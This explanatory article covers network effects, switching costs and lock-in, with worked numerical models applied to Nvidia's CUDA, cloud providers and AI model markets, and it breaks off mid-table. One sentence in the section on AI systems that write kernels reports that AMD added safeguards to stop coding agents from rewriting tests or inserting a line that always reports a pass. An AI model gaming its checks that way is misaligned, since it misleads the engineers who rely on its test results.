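# Network effects, switching costs and lock-in in AI and compute markets

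## How network effects and switching costs lock buyers in

Some products become more valuable to each user as more people use them. Economists call this a network effect. The effect is direct for telephones, since every new subscriber is one more person to call. An indirect network effect works through complementary products. For example, more owners of a games console attract more games, which attract more owners. Economists call these effects network externalities when buyers and sellers don't account for the benefit their choices bring to others.

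A switching cost is everything a customer must spend or give up to move to a rival, including money, time, retraining, risk and lost data. A customer is locked in when this cost exceeds the benefit of a rival's better offer. Network effects and switching costs both give a seller an advantage from past sales. A product's existing customers, called its installed base, attract new buyers through the network effect and stay because of switching costs. Nvidia benefits from both through CUDA, its software platform for programming its chips.

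In their survey *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) trace work on switching costs to a 1965 model by Reinhard Selten, though most of that work dates from the 1980s or later. Jeffrey Rohlfs published the pioneering model of demand with network effects in 1974.

### Four features that concentrate information markets

Markets for software and information have tended towards one or two dominant firms for generations. In *Economics*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, Anderson (2020) attributes this to four features. The first is low marginal cost. An extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, so competing sellers cut their prices towards zero and few recover what they spent on development. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* once cost $1,600 for 32 volumes, Microsoft then sold its Encarta encyclopedia for $49.95, and Wikipedia is free. The second feature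 is network effects. The third is economies of scale, where the cost per unit falls as output grows. Anderson also includes under this heading the leading firms' stores of user data and their ability to run many experiments on users. The fourth is technical lock-in, which arises when products do not work together. Much of this lock-in comes from the people who use the products, because retraining programmers costs more than replacing their tools.

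The four often occur together, so the effects of one are easily attributed to another. In *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, Varian distinguishes economies of scale, which lower the seller's average cost as it grows, from network effects, which raise what buyers will pay as the network grows. The distinction matters when someone proposes making rival products compatible, so that their users share one network. Compatibility removes the larger firm's network advantage but not its cost advantage. Lock-in binds only existing customers, and first-time buyers are still free to choose. Varian points out that in a market growing at 40% a year, a leader can be replaced quickly. WordStar and WordPerfect, for example, each dominated word processing and then lost the lead.

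### Why expectations choose the winner

A buyer who cares about the size of a network has to guess it before buying. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models this guess. Buyers first form expectations about how many customers each firm will have. The firms then choose how much to sell, taking those expectations as given, and prices follow. In equilibrium, each firm must have as many customers as buyers expected.

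Two firms with identical products and no costs are enough to show how it works. Suppose that each firm's price is

price = 9 + 1.2 × (expected network) − (total output)

The 9 is the most any buyer would pay for the product if nobody else used it. Each further unit has to reach a buyer who values the product by one less, so each unit of total output lowers the price by one. Holding the benefit of each extra user constant at 1.2 is a simplification, because in Katz and Shapiro's model that benefit shrinks as the network grows. A firm that sells one more unit gains the price of that unit but loses one on every unit it already sells, so it expands until the number of units it sells equals its price. Its profit is then the square of that number. Buyers' surplus, the difference between what they would have paid and what they do pay, is half the square of total output.

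| Outcome | Sales | Price | Profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible, market shared | 5 each | 5 | 25 each | 50 |
| Incompatible, one firm sells | 11.25 and 0 | 11.25 | 126.6 and 0 | 63.3 |
| Compatible | 15 each | 15 | 225 each | 450 |

The first two rows describe the same firms, products and buyers, and differ only in what buyers expect. If buyers expect the first firm to sell 11.25 and the second to sell nothing, the second firm's product comes with no network, and the most it could charge is 9 + 0 − 11.25, or minus 2.25. It would have to pay people to take the product, so it sells nothing, as buyers expected. The same argument holds with the firms reversed.

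The even split is also fragile. Let buyers expect in each round whatever they saw in the last one, and start them off expecting sales of 6 and 4 instead of 5 and 5. The firms then sell 6.2 and 3.8. In the next round they sell 6.44 and 3.56, and by the ninth the weaker firm sells nothing, after which the leader grows towards 11.25. This is tipping, the process by which a market with network effects moves to a single dominant product. (The rounds are an addition here; Katz and Shapiro's own model has a single period.)

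Firms therefore have good reason to try to shape buyers' expectations. Katz and Shapiro suggest that IBM's reputation as a market leader may explain its rapid rise in personal computers. Varian recalls that when two incompatible standards for 56K modems were competing, each side advertised that it had 80% of the market. Announcing products early and promising low future prices serve the same purpose.

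The model assumes that each buyer takes at most one brand. But when customers can multi-home, meaning use two or more competing suppliers at once, they have much less need to guess which product will win, and the pull towards a single product weakens.

### Why one network can be better, and why a leader may still refuse to share it

In the table, buyers' surplus is 63.3 with one seller and 50 with two incompatible ones. Buyers pay the single seller more than twice the price, but they gain more from the larger network than they lose from the lack of competition. Katz and Shapiro state the opposite ranking, with a sole seller selling less than an industry of several firms. In these numbers, the ranking depends on how soon the network benefit levels off. If the benefit can never exceed 10, a sole seller sells 9.5 and buyers' surplus is 45, which is less than two separate sellers give them. A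 competition authority therefore cannot assume that splitting a network will help its users or that it will hurt them.

When products are compatible, buyers get the benefit of the whole network and the firms still compete. Katz and Shapiro proved that total output is higher when all products are compatible than in any equilibrium where some are not. *Oligopoly with network effects*, by Amir, Evstigneev and Gama, later compared one shared network with incompatible networks under much more general demand, for markets in which the firms are alike. It found that output and total welfare are higher with the shared network. Showing the same for buyers' surplus required a more restrictive condition.

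A firm that expects to win the market may still refuse to make its product compatible with a rival's. In the table, even a sole seller would agree to compatibility, because its profit would rise from 126.6 to 225, but those figures assume a network benefit that grows without limit. If the benefit is capped at 12, a firm alone in the market sells 10.5 and earns 110, whereas with compatible products each firm sells 7 and earns 49. The leader would lose 61 and the rival would gain only 49, so the rival could not pay the leader enough to agree, even though compatibility would raise buyers' surplus from 55 to 98. If the two firms were instead selling 5 each without compatibility, both would welcome it, because each firm's profit would rise from 25 to 49.

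Varian quotes a formula from earlier work with Carl Shapiro in which a firm's value equals its share of the industry multiplied by the industry's total value. Compatibility raises the industry's value but reduces the leader's share, which gives the leader a reason to resist it. The historical record mostly fits this pattern. In the 1890s the Bell System refused competing telephone companies access to its long-distance service, and Ford took no interest in standard car parts until the late 1920s, when it recognized the savings.

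It also matters who decides whether products are compatible. Any firm can veto compatibility that needs a common standard, but a firm that can build an adapter alone does not need the leader's consent. Katz and Shapiro note that patent and copyright law largely determine which situation applies. In their view, an adapter can still reduce total welfare. In the capped example, compatibility adds about 31 to total welfare and 49 to the entrant's profit. The entrant would be willing to spend 40 on an adapter, leaving society worse off by about 9, because much of its profit comes from customers the leader loses.

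### Low prices first, high prices later

Network effects tie a buyer to other buyers, while switching costs tie a buyer to their own past purchases. Switching costs also produce a recognisable pattern of prices, low at first and higher later. In the simplest model in Farrell and Klemperer's survey, two identical firms compete for one customer over two periods and cannot commit to future prices. Suppose that serving the customer costs 100 in each period and that switching costs 30. In the second period the rival can offer 100, so the current supplier can charge just under 130. Both firms foresee this, so each is willing to give up 30 to win the customer at the start, and competition drives the first price down to 70. The customer pays 200 in total, which is exactly the cost of the service over both periods. Varian's everyday example is the $150 inkjet printer with $50 cartridges, where the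 printer is cheap because the cartridges are expensive.

In *Switching Costs*, notes to their business book *Information Rules*, Shapiro and Varian (1998) apply the same logic to an internet provider whose customers pay monthly. To win customers from a rival, a new provider must offer a first-month discount equal to the switching cost, which it recovers through a small markup in every later month. With a switching cost of $50 and interest at 1% a month, the markup is about 50 cents, and the present value of all the markups (what that future money is worth today) is $50. If each customer also brings in advertising revenue, that revenue offsets the provider's costs, and the monthly price may fall below the cost of the service.

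*Information Rules* gives a rule for valuing an installed base. The present value of the profit from an existing customer equals the total switching cost plus the present value of any advantage the current supplier has in quality or cost. The total switching cost includes what both the customer and the new supplier spend on the switch. In an example from *Recognizing Lock-In*, a set of lecture slides on the book's argument, changing internet providers costs the customer $50 and the new provider $25. A new provider that expects to earn $100 from the customer can cover both costs and win the customer, but one that expects to earn $70 cannot.

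Anderson applies the rule to a company with 100 staff who each use Microsoft Office at $150 a copy, or $15,000 in total. LibreOffice is free, so the company would switch if installing it, retraining the staff and converting the files cost less than $15,000. If switching cost more than that, Microsoft would raise its price. With a switching cost of $20,000, the price could rise to nearly $200 a copy. It could rise to nearly $230 if Office also had features worth $3,000 to the company that LibreOffice lacked.

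The rule rests on several assumptions that real markets meet to varying degrees. Rivals must be identical and compete hard enough to offer new customers a price that leaves no profit. The supplier must also know roughly what each customer's switching cost is and be able to charge accordingly. Tuck School of Business' *Lock In* gives the example of a telephone company that can extract about $99 from a customer with a $100 switching cost, provided it can charge different groups different fees. If the supplier has to charge everyone the same price, it must choose between losing the customers who can switch most easily and charging the rest less than they would pay to avoid switching.

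Switching costs change over time. Lock-in to equipment weakens as the equipment ages, while lock-in through training and stored data grows. In the previous edition of Anderson's textbook, the same example had Office at $500 a copy. Anderson attributes the fall in price to Google Docs and similar services, which made it easier to leave, and adds that online subscriptions have since created a new form of lock-in because the provider now holds the customer's data. Suppliers also deliberately create switching costs. In *Lock 'em Up!*, an excerpt from their book, Shapiro and Varian (1998) give the example of airline loyalty schemes, where travellers who change carrier lose their unused miles and frequent-flyer privileges.

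Switching costs are hard to measure. Farrell and Klemperer report two estimates. Shum (1999) estimated that American households behaved as if switching breakfast cereals cost them $3.43, more than the price of any brand. Kim and colleagues (2003) put the cost of switching banks in Norway at about 4% of a customer's loan. Both estimates assume that buyers don't consider future prices, while the theory is mostly about buyers and sellers who do. The estimates are therefore better evidence that switching costs exist than of their size.

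### Can a market get stuck with the worse product?

Lock-in matters partly because the product that wins may not be the best one. David (1985) argued this in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, using the typewriter keyboard as his example. AcaWiki's summary of the paper lists three conditions in his account: the parts of the system depend on one another, as keyboards do on typists' training; a method becomes cheaper as more people use it; and the investment is hard to reverse, since few trained typists want to learn again. In David's account, QWERTY held its place against a better layout, the Dvorak keyboard, because it came first. Brian Arthur generalised the argument with a model in which each adoption of a technology makes the next more attractive, so chance events early on can settle the outcome permanently.

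Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) re-examined the typing experiments in *The Fable of the Keys* and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. A 1944 US Navy study reported speed gains of up to 75% among typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards. But according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, a 1956 government test found QWERTY at least as efficient, and research over the next two decades showed little or no advantage for Dvorak. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and describes QWERTY and its foreign variants as highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs.

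Liebowitz and Margolis seem to have the stronger argument about keyboards, but in theory an inferior product can still survive. In the two-firm example with the original, uncapped numbers, suppose the second firm improves its product so that every buyer values it at 2 more than the first firm's. If buyers still expect the first firm to take the market, the second could charge at most 11 − 11.25, which is below zero, so it still sells nothing. If buyers had expected the better product to win, it would have sold 13.75, and buyers' surplus would have been 95 instead of 63. As long as expectations favour the first firm, the second needs an advantage of more than 2.25 to sell anything, a threshold set by the strength of the network effect.

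Railway gauges are a less disputed example of this mechanism. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* reports that railways have nearly always built new lines to the gauge of the lines they connect to, even when their engineers favoured another, and that they are reluctant to convert existing lines unless neighbouring railways do too.

Farrell and Klemperer divide the keyboard question into two questions that are useful for any market. The first is whether the winner passed a fair test when the market tipped, and the second is whether replacing it would be worthwhile today. The first answer doesn't settle the second, because a product that was the best available when it won may be worth replacing now, while one that won by luck may not be.

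### When competition to win the market makes up for later lock-in

The customer who paid 70 and then 130 was locked in but lost nothing by it. Farrell and Klemperer consider how competition for the market, in which firms fight to win customers for the long term, can replace ordinary competition within it. It can even be fiercer, because buyers who all want to join the winner care less about small differences between products. A high price to existing customers therefore doesn't prove harm by itself, since they may have been compensated in advance through a lower initial price.

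They think things usually work out less well. Even when the totals balance, buyers who face a price of 70 and then 130 tend to buy too much in the first period and too little in the second. Firms may also spend their expected profits on marketing, which does little for customers, instead of on lower prices. With network effects, the discounts can go to the early adopters whose choices tip the market, while later buyers pay the high prices.

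Competition for the market protects buyers only if a better offer can win the market. The most serious failure occurs when buyers' expectations prevent this. Suppose everyone knows that one firm could make the best product, and so could win back the market after losing any one group of customers. Farrell and Klemperer show that buyers may then all rationally choose that firm, even if it never makes that product or cuts its price. Rivals' offers have no effect, so the firm does not respond to them.

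Switching costs also hinder entrants that need to win over existing customers, perhaps to reach a workable size, because they have to compensate those customers for switching. Small entrants that want only new customers have room when an established firm must charge old and new customers the same price, since that firm is tempted to keep the price high and profit from the customers it already has. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms, especially dominant ones, probably choose incompatibility too often, and they favour policy that leans towards compatibility.

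Most of this literature studies either network effects or switching costs alone. Suleymanova and Wey (2008), in *Bertrand Competition in Markets with Network Effects and Switching Costs*, model both together with two incompatible products and find that the outcome depends on their relative strength. When switching costs dominate, the firms share the market because each keeps much of its installed base. When network effects dominate, either firm may take the whole market, or they may share it. The firm with the larger installed base is certain to take the whole market only within a range between these two cases. If either force grows over time, monopoly becomes almost inevitable. However, the repeated version of the model assumes that buyers do not look ahead, and buyers who did might act sooner to avoid monopoly.

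## Estimating what it costs to leave Nvidia or a cloud provider

Anyone who claims that a buyer is locked in should be able to estimate what a move would cost and what it would save. The estimate has four steps:

1. List everything the buyer would have to rebuild or replace.
2. Put a price on each item.
3. Compare the total with the saving over the life of the equipment or contract.
4. Check whether the supplier's market share has another cause, such as a better product or a shortage of rival ones.

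### What a move away from CUDA involves

An AI chip runs kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Kernels written for CUDA do not run directly on rival chips. A buyer can depend on CUDA at several layers, most of which involve both a switching cost and an indirect network effect.

| Layer | Switching cost: what the buyer must redo | Indirect network effect: what other users bring |
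|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Rewrite and tune its own kernels | Kernels that outsiders publish for Nvidia chips first |
| Libraries of ready-made kernels | Replace Nvidia's libraries and retest | Specialist libraries for the largest group of users |
| Frameworks such as PyTorch, used to build models | Little, unless it has added custom code | Bug reports and fixes from users of the same chips |
| Networking between chips | Replace equipment and retune | Multi-machine software that developers test on Nvidia systems |
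| Staff | Retrain | A larger pool of CUDA programmers to hire |

A buyer pays most switching costs once, but the network effect continues after the move because the rival's chips still have fewer users and less third-party software. The buyer may have slower code or wait longer for support for new models, so the network effect belongs in the running costs.

Kernels are the best documented part of the switching cost. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes how Meta runs advertising models on Nvidia chips, AMD chips and its own MTIA chips. An expert takes two to eight weeks to produce each platform's version of a kernel. The chips differ in how they store data and divide up work, so programmers often have to restructure a kernel instead of translating it line by line. New hardware generations arrive every 12 to 18 months and undo much of the tuning. Buyers who stay with Nvidia also have to retune,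 so only the extra work of supporting a rival counts as a switching cost.

A missing kernel can be worse than a slow one. Meta's models use more than 200 operations just to prepare data. If one of those operations has no kernel for the new chip, data preparation has to run on separate CPUs. In one such setup, the time within which 99% of requests finished rose from 61 to 97 milliseconds, close to the service's 100-millisecond limit.

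Large models also run across many machines, where the gap between Nvidia and AMD is wider. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, report that AMD's software has improved greatly on single machines, but that the techniques for spreading a model over many machines still fail in some combinations, though they work individually. At one load, a DeepSeek model running on AMD chips scored about 80% on a mathematics test, against 94% at other loads. Nvidia also sells the networking equipment that connects the machines. That business brought in more than $31 billion in Nvidia's 2026 financial year, according to *Nvidia's Investment Boom* (2026), a study by the campaign group SOMO.

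The number of research papers citing a chip is a rough measure of the indirect network effect, since researchers tend to publish code for the chips they use. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), compiled by an investor, counted 472 papers citing AMD chips in 2026, up from 251 in 2025. Papers citing Huawei's Ascend 910 rose from 137 to 213, but Nvidia remained the default.

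### Ways around CUDA

ROCm is AMD's counterpart to CUDA, and AMD (2026) describes three ways to move to it. Programs that rely only on a modern framework need no code changes. Programs with custom dependencies need small local fixes, often using open-source substitutes. Buyers with their own CUDA kernels can convert them in stages using HIP, a programming model that closely resembles CUDA. This is the vendor's account of getting a program to run, and making it run fast may take much longer.

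Triton is a language in which a programmer writes a kernel once and a compiler produces versions for Nvidia's, AMD's and Meta's chips. Meta has more than 8,000 Triton kernels, more than it has in CUDA. Writing in Triton from the start makes multi-homing much cheaper for a buyer, although the kernels may still need tuning for each chip.

A translation layer is an adapter that lets existing CUDA programs run on other chips. A rival could build one without Nvidia's consent, but Nvidia has used its CUDA licence to restrict this. The *EULA* (2026) forbids users to reverse-engineer the output of Nvidia's tools in order to translate it for a non-Nvidia platform. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* traced the clause to the licence installed with CUDA 11.6 and later versions. The clause appeared to target some Chinese chip makers and ZLUDA, a translation project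 in which Intel and AMD had both taken part.

Another clause licenses the toolkit only for developing applications that run on Nvidia chips. But developers keep the rights to their own applications, so converting their own source code with HIP looks safer than translating compiled programs. The restriction therefore matters most to buyers who depend on CUDA software whose source code they don't have.

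Nvidia resists compatibility in some cases but not all. Shan and colleagues report that in June 2026 it accepted AMD's additions to NIXL, Nvidia's library for moving data between machines. A year earlier, Nvidia had told them it would not help AMD adapt to changes in another of its communication libraries.

### When a port pays for itself

Suppose a buyer runs 10,000 Nvidia chips all year at $3.00 an hour each. A rival charges $2.40, but the buyer's ported code runs at only 85% of the speed, so the same work takes more chip-hours. (All the prices here are invented.) The saving for each hour of Nvidia time replaced is

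$3.00 − ($2.40 ÷ 0.85) = $0.176

The price gap of 60 cents shrinks to less than 18. Over 87.6 million chip-hours a year, the buyer saves about $15.5 million.

| Buyer | Saving over three years | If porting costs $20 million | If porting costs $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | $46.4 million | Moves, gains $26.4 million | Moves, gains $44.4 million |
| 1,000 chips | $4.6 million | Stays, would lose $15.4 million | Moves, gains $2.6 million |

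Both buyers need the same software, so porting it costs them the same amount, but the larger buyer spreads that cost over ten times as many chips. If the port costs $20 million and savings are counted over three years, a buyer needs about 4,300 chips to break even. The same product can therefore lock in small buyers but not large ones.

The $20 million could represent 500 kernels that each take five weeks of an expert's time at $8,000 a week. With Meta's range of two to eight weeks per kernel, the total cost would be $8 million to $32 million, and the break-even point would be about 1,700 to 6,900 chips. This kind of estimate can separate a university from a large cloud company, but it can't classify buyers in between.

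The speed of the ported code matters even more. If it ran at 90% of the original speed instead of 85%, the large buyer's annual saving would nearly double, to $29.2 million. At 80%, moving would save nothing, so no buyer would have a financial reason to move even if porting were free.

The timing of the move can affect its cost as much as porting the software does. If the large buyer rented both sets of chips for one month while it tested the new system, the overlap would cost another $20.6 million. A growing buyer can avoid most of this cost by leaving its existing work on Nvidia and putting new work on the rival's chips.

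Nvidia could also respond by cutting its price by about 10 cents an hour, which would be enough to keep the large buyer. If Nvidia can charge each customer a different price, it could raise the small buyer's price to about $3.58 an hour before a $20 million port became worthwhile.

### AI systems that write kernels

AI systems could reduce the cost of porting towards $2 million or less. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) reports model fees of about $4 to $5 per task, covering 40 attempts to improve a kernel. Producing a first CUDA version from PyTorch code took about 15 minutes. These figures are for kernels that run on Nvidia chips and exclude engineers' time, but the fees are far below the $40,000 per kernel in the example.

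AI models' success at moving code to other chips varies with the task. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) tested models on translating PyTorch code into HIP. GPT-5, a 2025 model since surpassed by newer ones, produced code that compiled in 75.5% of cases but was correct in only 24.0%. When the task was to improve a working HIP kernel, 87% of its answers were correct. Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model trained on AMD examples, scored 34.0% on translation and 84% on improvement. GPT-5's low translation score was therefore probably due partly to unfamiliarity with AMD's platform. If so, the larger stock of public CUDA code gives Nvidia an indirect network effect in AI-written software too, though rivals can reduce it by publishing training data.

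*Kaizen* (2026) reports 79% correctness for the best of a set of models trained to convert CUDA into OpenMP, a programming standard that works across vendors.

Systems that test their own output and try again do much better. Meta's KernelEvolve produced correct versions of all 160 PyTorch operations tested on each of three hardware platforms, and it reduced development time from weeks to hours. The system uses stored notes about each chip, so it can write kernels even for private designs missing from the model's training data. Meta has unusual engineering resources and was measuring its own system, so a smaller buyer might not match these results. Still, the results cover models that Meta runs in production as well as benchmark problems.

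Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said that one engineer connected a rack of AMD chips to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, told it to get the machine working and left for the weekend. Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026) reports that the performance of Anthropic's leading model on the rack rose throughout the weekend, and that Anthropic declined AMD's offer of engineering help. Brown told the story at an AMD event, the day after AMD had announced an investment of up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and made no comparison with Nvidia. His account is good evidence that getting started on AMD chips now takes little engineering work, but weaker evidence of how fast the model eventually runs on them.

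Checking the code that AI agents write now takes up much of the work. AMD's *AgentKernelArena* points out that most public tests don't measure whether an AI system can navigate a whole codebase and change it safely. Shan and colleagues describe safeguards that AMD added to stop agents from rewriting the tests or inserting a line that always reports a pass. Every agent also needs chips to test its code on, and AMD's own developers are short of them.

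If AI does reduce the cost of the port to $2 million, the break-even in the example falls from 4,300 chips to about 430. The customer would still have to pay for new networking equipment and for running two systems during the move. Nvidia's customers can use the same AI tools to speed up their existing code, so cheaper porting will not necessarily close the gap in speed.

### Does Nvidia's share come from lock-in?

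Nvidia's market share depends on what is counted. SOMO puts it at more than 80 to 90% of data-centre graphics processors, which exclude the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article about Nvidia's rivals, puts it at about 90% of AI accelerators, without stating a measure. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) reported in November that Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power.

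The share of computing power, though approximate, is the better guide to whether buyers have alternatives, because it includes chips that companies make for their own use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, converts each chip into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 by comparing their specified maximum speeds, which can differ from real performance. Most of its uncertainty ranges span a factor of about two.

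The largest buyers already use several kinds of chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, own most of the world's AI computing power. Two of them, Google and Amazon, have their own chips, called TPUs and Trainium. Meta and OpenAI have each agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD chips. AMD says Anthropic, which already uses its previous generation of chips, will deploy up to 2 gigawatts more, starting in the first half of 2027.

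This roughly matches the worked example's prediction, since all these buyers are far above the break-even. But they have not abandoned Nvidia. Huxiu lists Google and Amazon among Nvidia's main customers. The trend is also disputed. In June, Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, described Nvidia's dominance as spreading from training models to running them. In November, The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reported that smaller rivals had begun to win converts even before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned.

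Chinese firms' use of Huawei chips is harder to interpret. Epoch AI (2026) attributes all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers because it found no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. US export controls have restricted Nvidia's sales in China, so many of these customers could not simply have stayed with Nvidia. Their use of Huawei chips shows that firms can leave CUDA when they have to, but it is little evidence of whether they would leave to save money.

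At least three other things could explain Nvidia's share:

- **Performance.** The cleanest test is a buyer with no CUDA code who is starting a new project. If such buyers still choose Nvidia, their own switching costs cannot be the reason, though better chips or the indirect network effect could be. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) claims that its new Helios system produces up to 30% more output per dollar than Nvidia's equivalent, but that comparison is AMD's own.
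- **Scarce supply.** Huxiu reports that cloud companies are building data centres faster than the supply of chips is growing, and that Nvidia has secured advanced manufacturing capacity at TSMC. When every chip sells, AMD can gain customers even if switching is expensive, and Nvidia can keep its sales even if switching is cheap.
- **Finance.** Nvidia invests in its customers. Its planned investment in OpenAI, for example, came with agreements to buy Nvidia systems. AMD has offered OpenAI and Meta share options that Shan and colleagues estimate could return about 105% of the price of the chips, if AMD's share price reaches $600 and the two buy enough.

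AMD's share options resemble the discounts an entrant must offer to compensate buyers for switching. But AMD may also be offering them because a well-known customer persuades others that its platform will last. Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, some 20 percentage points above its closest competitor's, is also an ambiguous measure of switching costs, because lock-in, better chips and scarcity would each produce a high margin.

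The evidence suggests that CUDA makes leaving Nvidia expensive for buyers with a lot of custom code and few chips, while the largest buyers can leave and have partly done so. Nobody can yet tell how much market share Nvidia would keep if porting were free, because chips have been scarce throughout the period in which rivals became credible.

### Leaving a cloud provider

The same procedure works for cloud computing. The best evidence is *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), the final decision of an inquiry by the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The inquiry examined four possible reasons why customers stay with their provider.

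**Egress fees** are charges for moving data out of a provider's systems. At a hypothetical price of 8 cents a gigabyte, a customer with a million gigabytes would pay $80,000 to move it all out. A customer who stays with two providers and moves 200,000 gigabytes between them every month would pay $192,000 a year. Waiving the fee only for customers who leave entirely therefore does little to make multi-homing cheaper. The CMA found that the fees most affect smaller customers and those with a lot of stored data. According to The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, have since extended free transfers to UK customers who move a single service.

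**Proprietary services** often cost more to replace. Each provider's databases and other tools have their own features and interfaces, so a customer who has built on them must rewrite software and retrain staff. Ten engineers working for six months at $200,000 a year each would cost $1 million, more than twelve times the one-off egress bill above. The CMA also cited delays in sending data between clouds and a lack of information from providers about how to overcome these barriers.

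**Committed-spend discounts** give a customer lower prices in return for a promise to spend a minimum amount. A customer who has promised $3 million over three years and wants to leave after spending $2 million still owes the last $1 million. That cost disappears when the contract ends, and rivals can bid for the next one. The CMA found these agreements widespread but concluded that, in their current form, they do not harm competition because rivals can compete against them profitably.

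**Software licensing** makes a rival cloud provider's offer worse. Many companies depend on Microsoft products such as Windows Server and SQL Server, which Microsoft also supplies to its cloud competitors, AWS and Google. For some products, AWS and Google can pay Microsoft more than some of Microsoft's own cloud customers do. In most cases, customers also cannot take licences they already own to AWS or Google. In the estimate, these terms reduce the saving from choosing a rival rather than add to the cost of moving, and they affect new customers as well as existing ones. The CMA found that these licensing practices harm competition.

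The CMA found that in 2024, Microsoft and AWS each had 30 to 40% of the market for cloud infrastructure (rented processing, storage and networking) in the UK and the European Economic Area, and Google had 5 to 10%. It also found that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year. More customers, especially large ones, used several providers, but most of their spending still went to one.

A low switching rate could also mean that customers are satisfied. The CMA was also concerned because many customers thought the costs of switching or using several clouds outweighed the benefits, and because the two leading firms, Microsoft and AWS, had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. Even so, lock-in explains only part of the concentration. Data centres require huge investments that a failed entrant could not recover, and larger providers have lower average costs. Both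 companies disputed the findings, according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report*.

Market shares can also change without much switching. UK spending on cloud services grew by nearly 30% a year from 2020 to 2024, while Microsoft's share of infrastructure rose and AWS's fell. Because so few customers changed provider, most of that shift must have come from new customers and growing workloads. AI could eventually affect which providers gain from that growth, but the CMA found that in 2025 it still played only a limited role in customers' choice of cloud.

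## Judging whether one AI provider will take the market

AI providers serve two main markets. Businesses and software developers usually reach a model through an API, which lets their own programs send it requests. They pay by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Consumers mostly use an assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, often without paying. To judge whether one provider could take either market, it helps to ask whether the product improves because other people use it, whether customers use several providers at once, how fast they respond to a better or cheaper model, and what they would lose by leaving.

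### Does an assistant improve because other people use it?

The fullest official study is the Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), an opinion by the French competition authority on AI agents, which it defines to include both assistants such as ChatGPT and systems that carry out multi-step tasks. The authority saw no sign of direct network effects, since a ChatGPT user gains nothing immediate when someone else joins. It thinks the absence of these effects may help new entrants. But it found two weaker links between users. Providers can use people's requests and reactions to improve the answers everyone gets, and a large user base attracts complements such as plug-ins, software services and advertisers.

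An assistant's memory of a user's projects is a switching cost rather than a network effect, because it would improve that user's answers even if the assistant had no other users. Data that improves everyone's answers is a network effect, although Anderson groups it with economies of scale. Whether it can tip a market depends on how soon the benefit levels off and whether rivals can get similar data.

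One way to get it is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The claims remain contested. Taboga also explains why copying may work poorly on long tasks. If a copied model has a probability ε of departing from the original's behaviour at each step, the probability of at least one departure in T steps is

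1 − (1 − ε)^T

If a copied model has an independent 1% chance of making an error at each step, its chance of making at least one is about 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred. The copy was trained on the original's successes but has not learned to recover from its own mistakes. A data advantage may therefore last longer for agents than for assistants that give short answers, though Taboga considers the question open.

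AI providers' economies of scale also differ from those of ordinary software, because answering each request takes computing power. A large provider spreads the cost of training over more customers, but the Autorité de la concurrence notes that the total cost of answering requests can far exceed the cost of training, and that an agent's task may use up to 1,000 times as many tokens as an ordinary one. High training costs favour a few large firms, but they don't make the leading firm's product better as it gains customers.

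Agents that deal with one another could create a direct network effect. If one provider's agents could trade only with each other, every new user would make joining that provider more worthwhile. Under an open standard, users of every provider would share that benefit. The French authority warns that a single firm might control such standards, but when it published its opinion, people in France could not yet buy goods through an agent.

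### How quickly business customers move

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. It used daily usage figures for 249 models from January to April 2025 to examine the release of three new ones. Use of each jumped at once and settled within weeks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew its usage mainly from the previous Claude Sonnet, with no obvious loss for rival firms. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to add usage without taking it from other models.

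Fradkin also found that four popular apps, two for programming and two for chat, all used more than one model. This is good evidence that apps multi-home but weaker evidence that their users do, because the data would look the same if each user stuck to one model. OpenRouter also makes switching unusually easy, so a typical business probably switches less readily than these figures suggest.

Even on OpenRouter, some customers passed up a cheaper model with better test results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular model in both programming apps, although it cost $3 per million tokens and Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25. Claude scored 60.4% on a programming test without its extended reasoning mode, compared with Gemini's 72.9%. Fradkin could not tell whether users were locked in or liked something about Claude that the test did not measure.

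Larger shifts came later. The table gives Taboga's estimates of weekly usage on OpenRouter, in trillions of tokens. The four US firms are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the figures cover only their closed models. A closed model's developer keeps its weights private, while anyone can download an open-weight model and run it. (The weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned.)

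| Week beginning | All models | Four US firms' closed models | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
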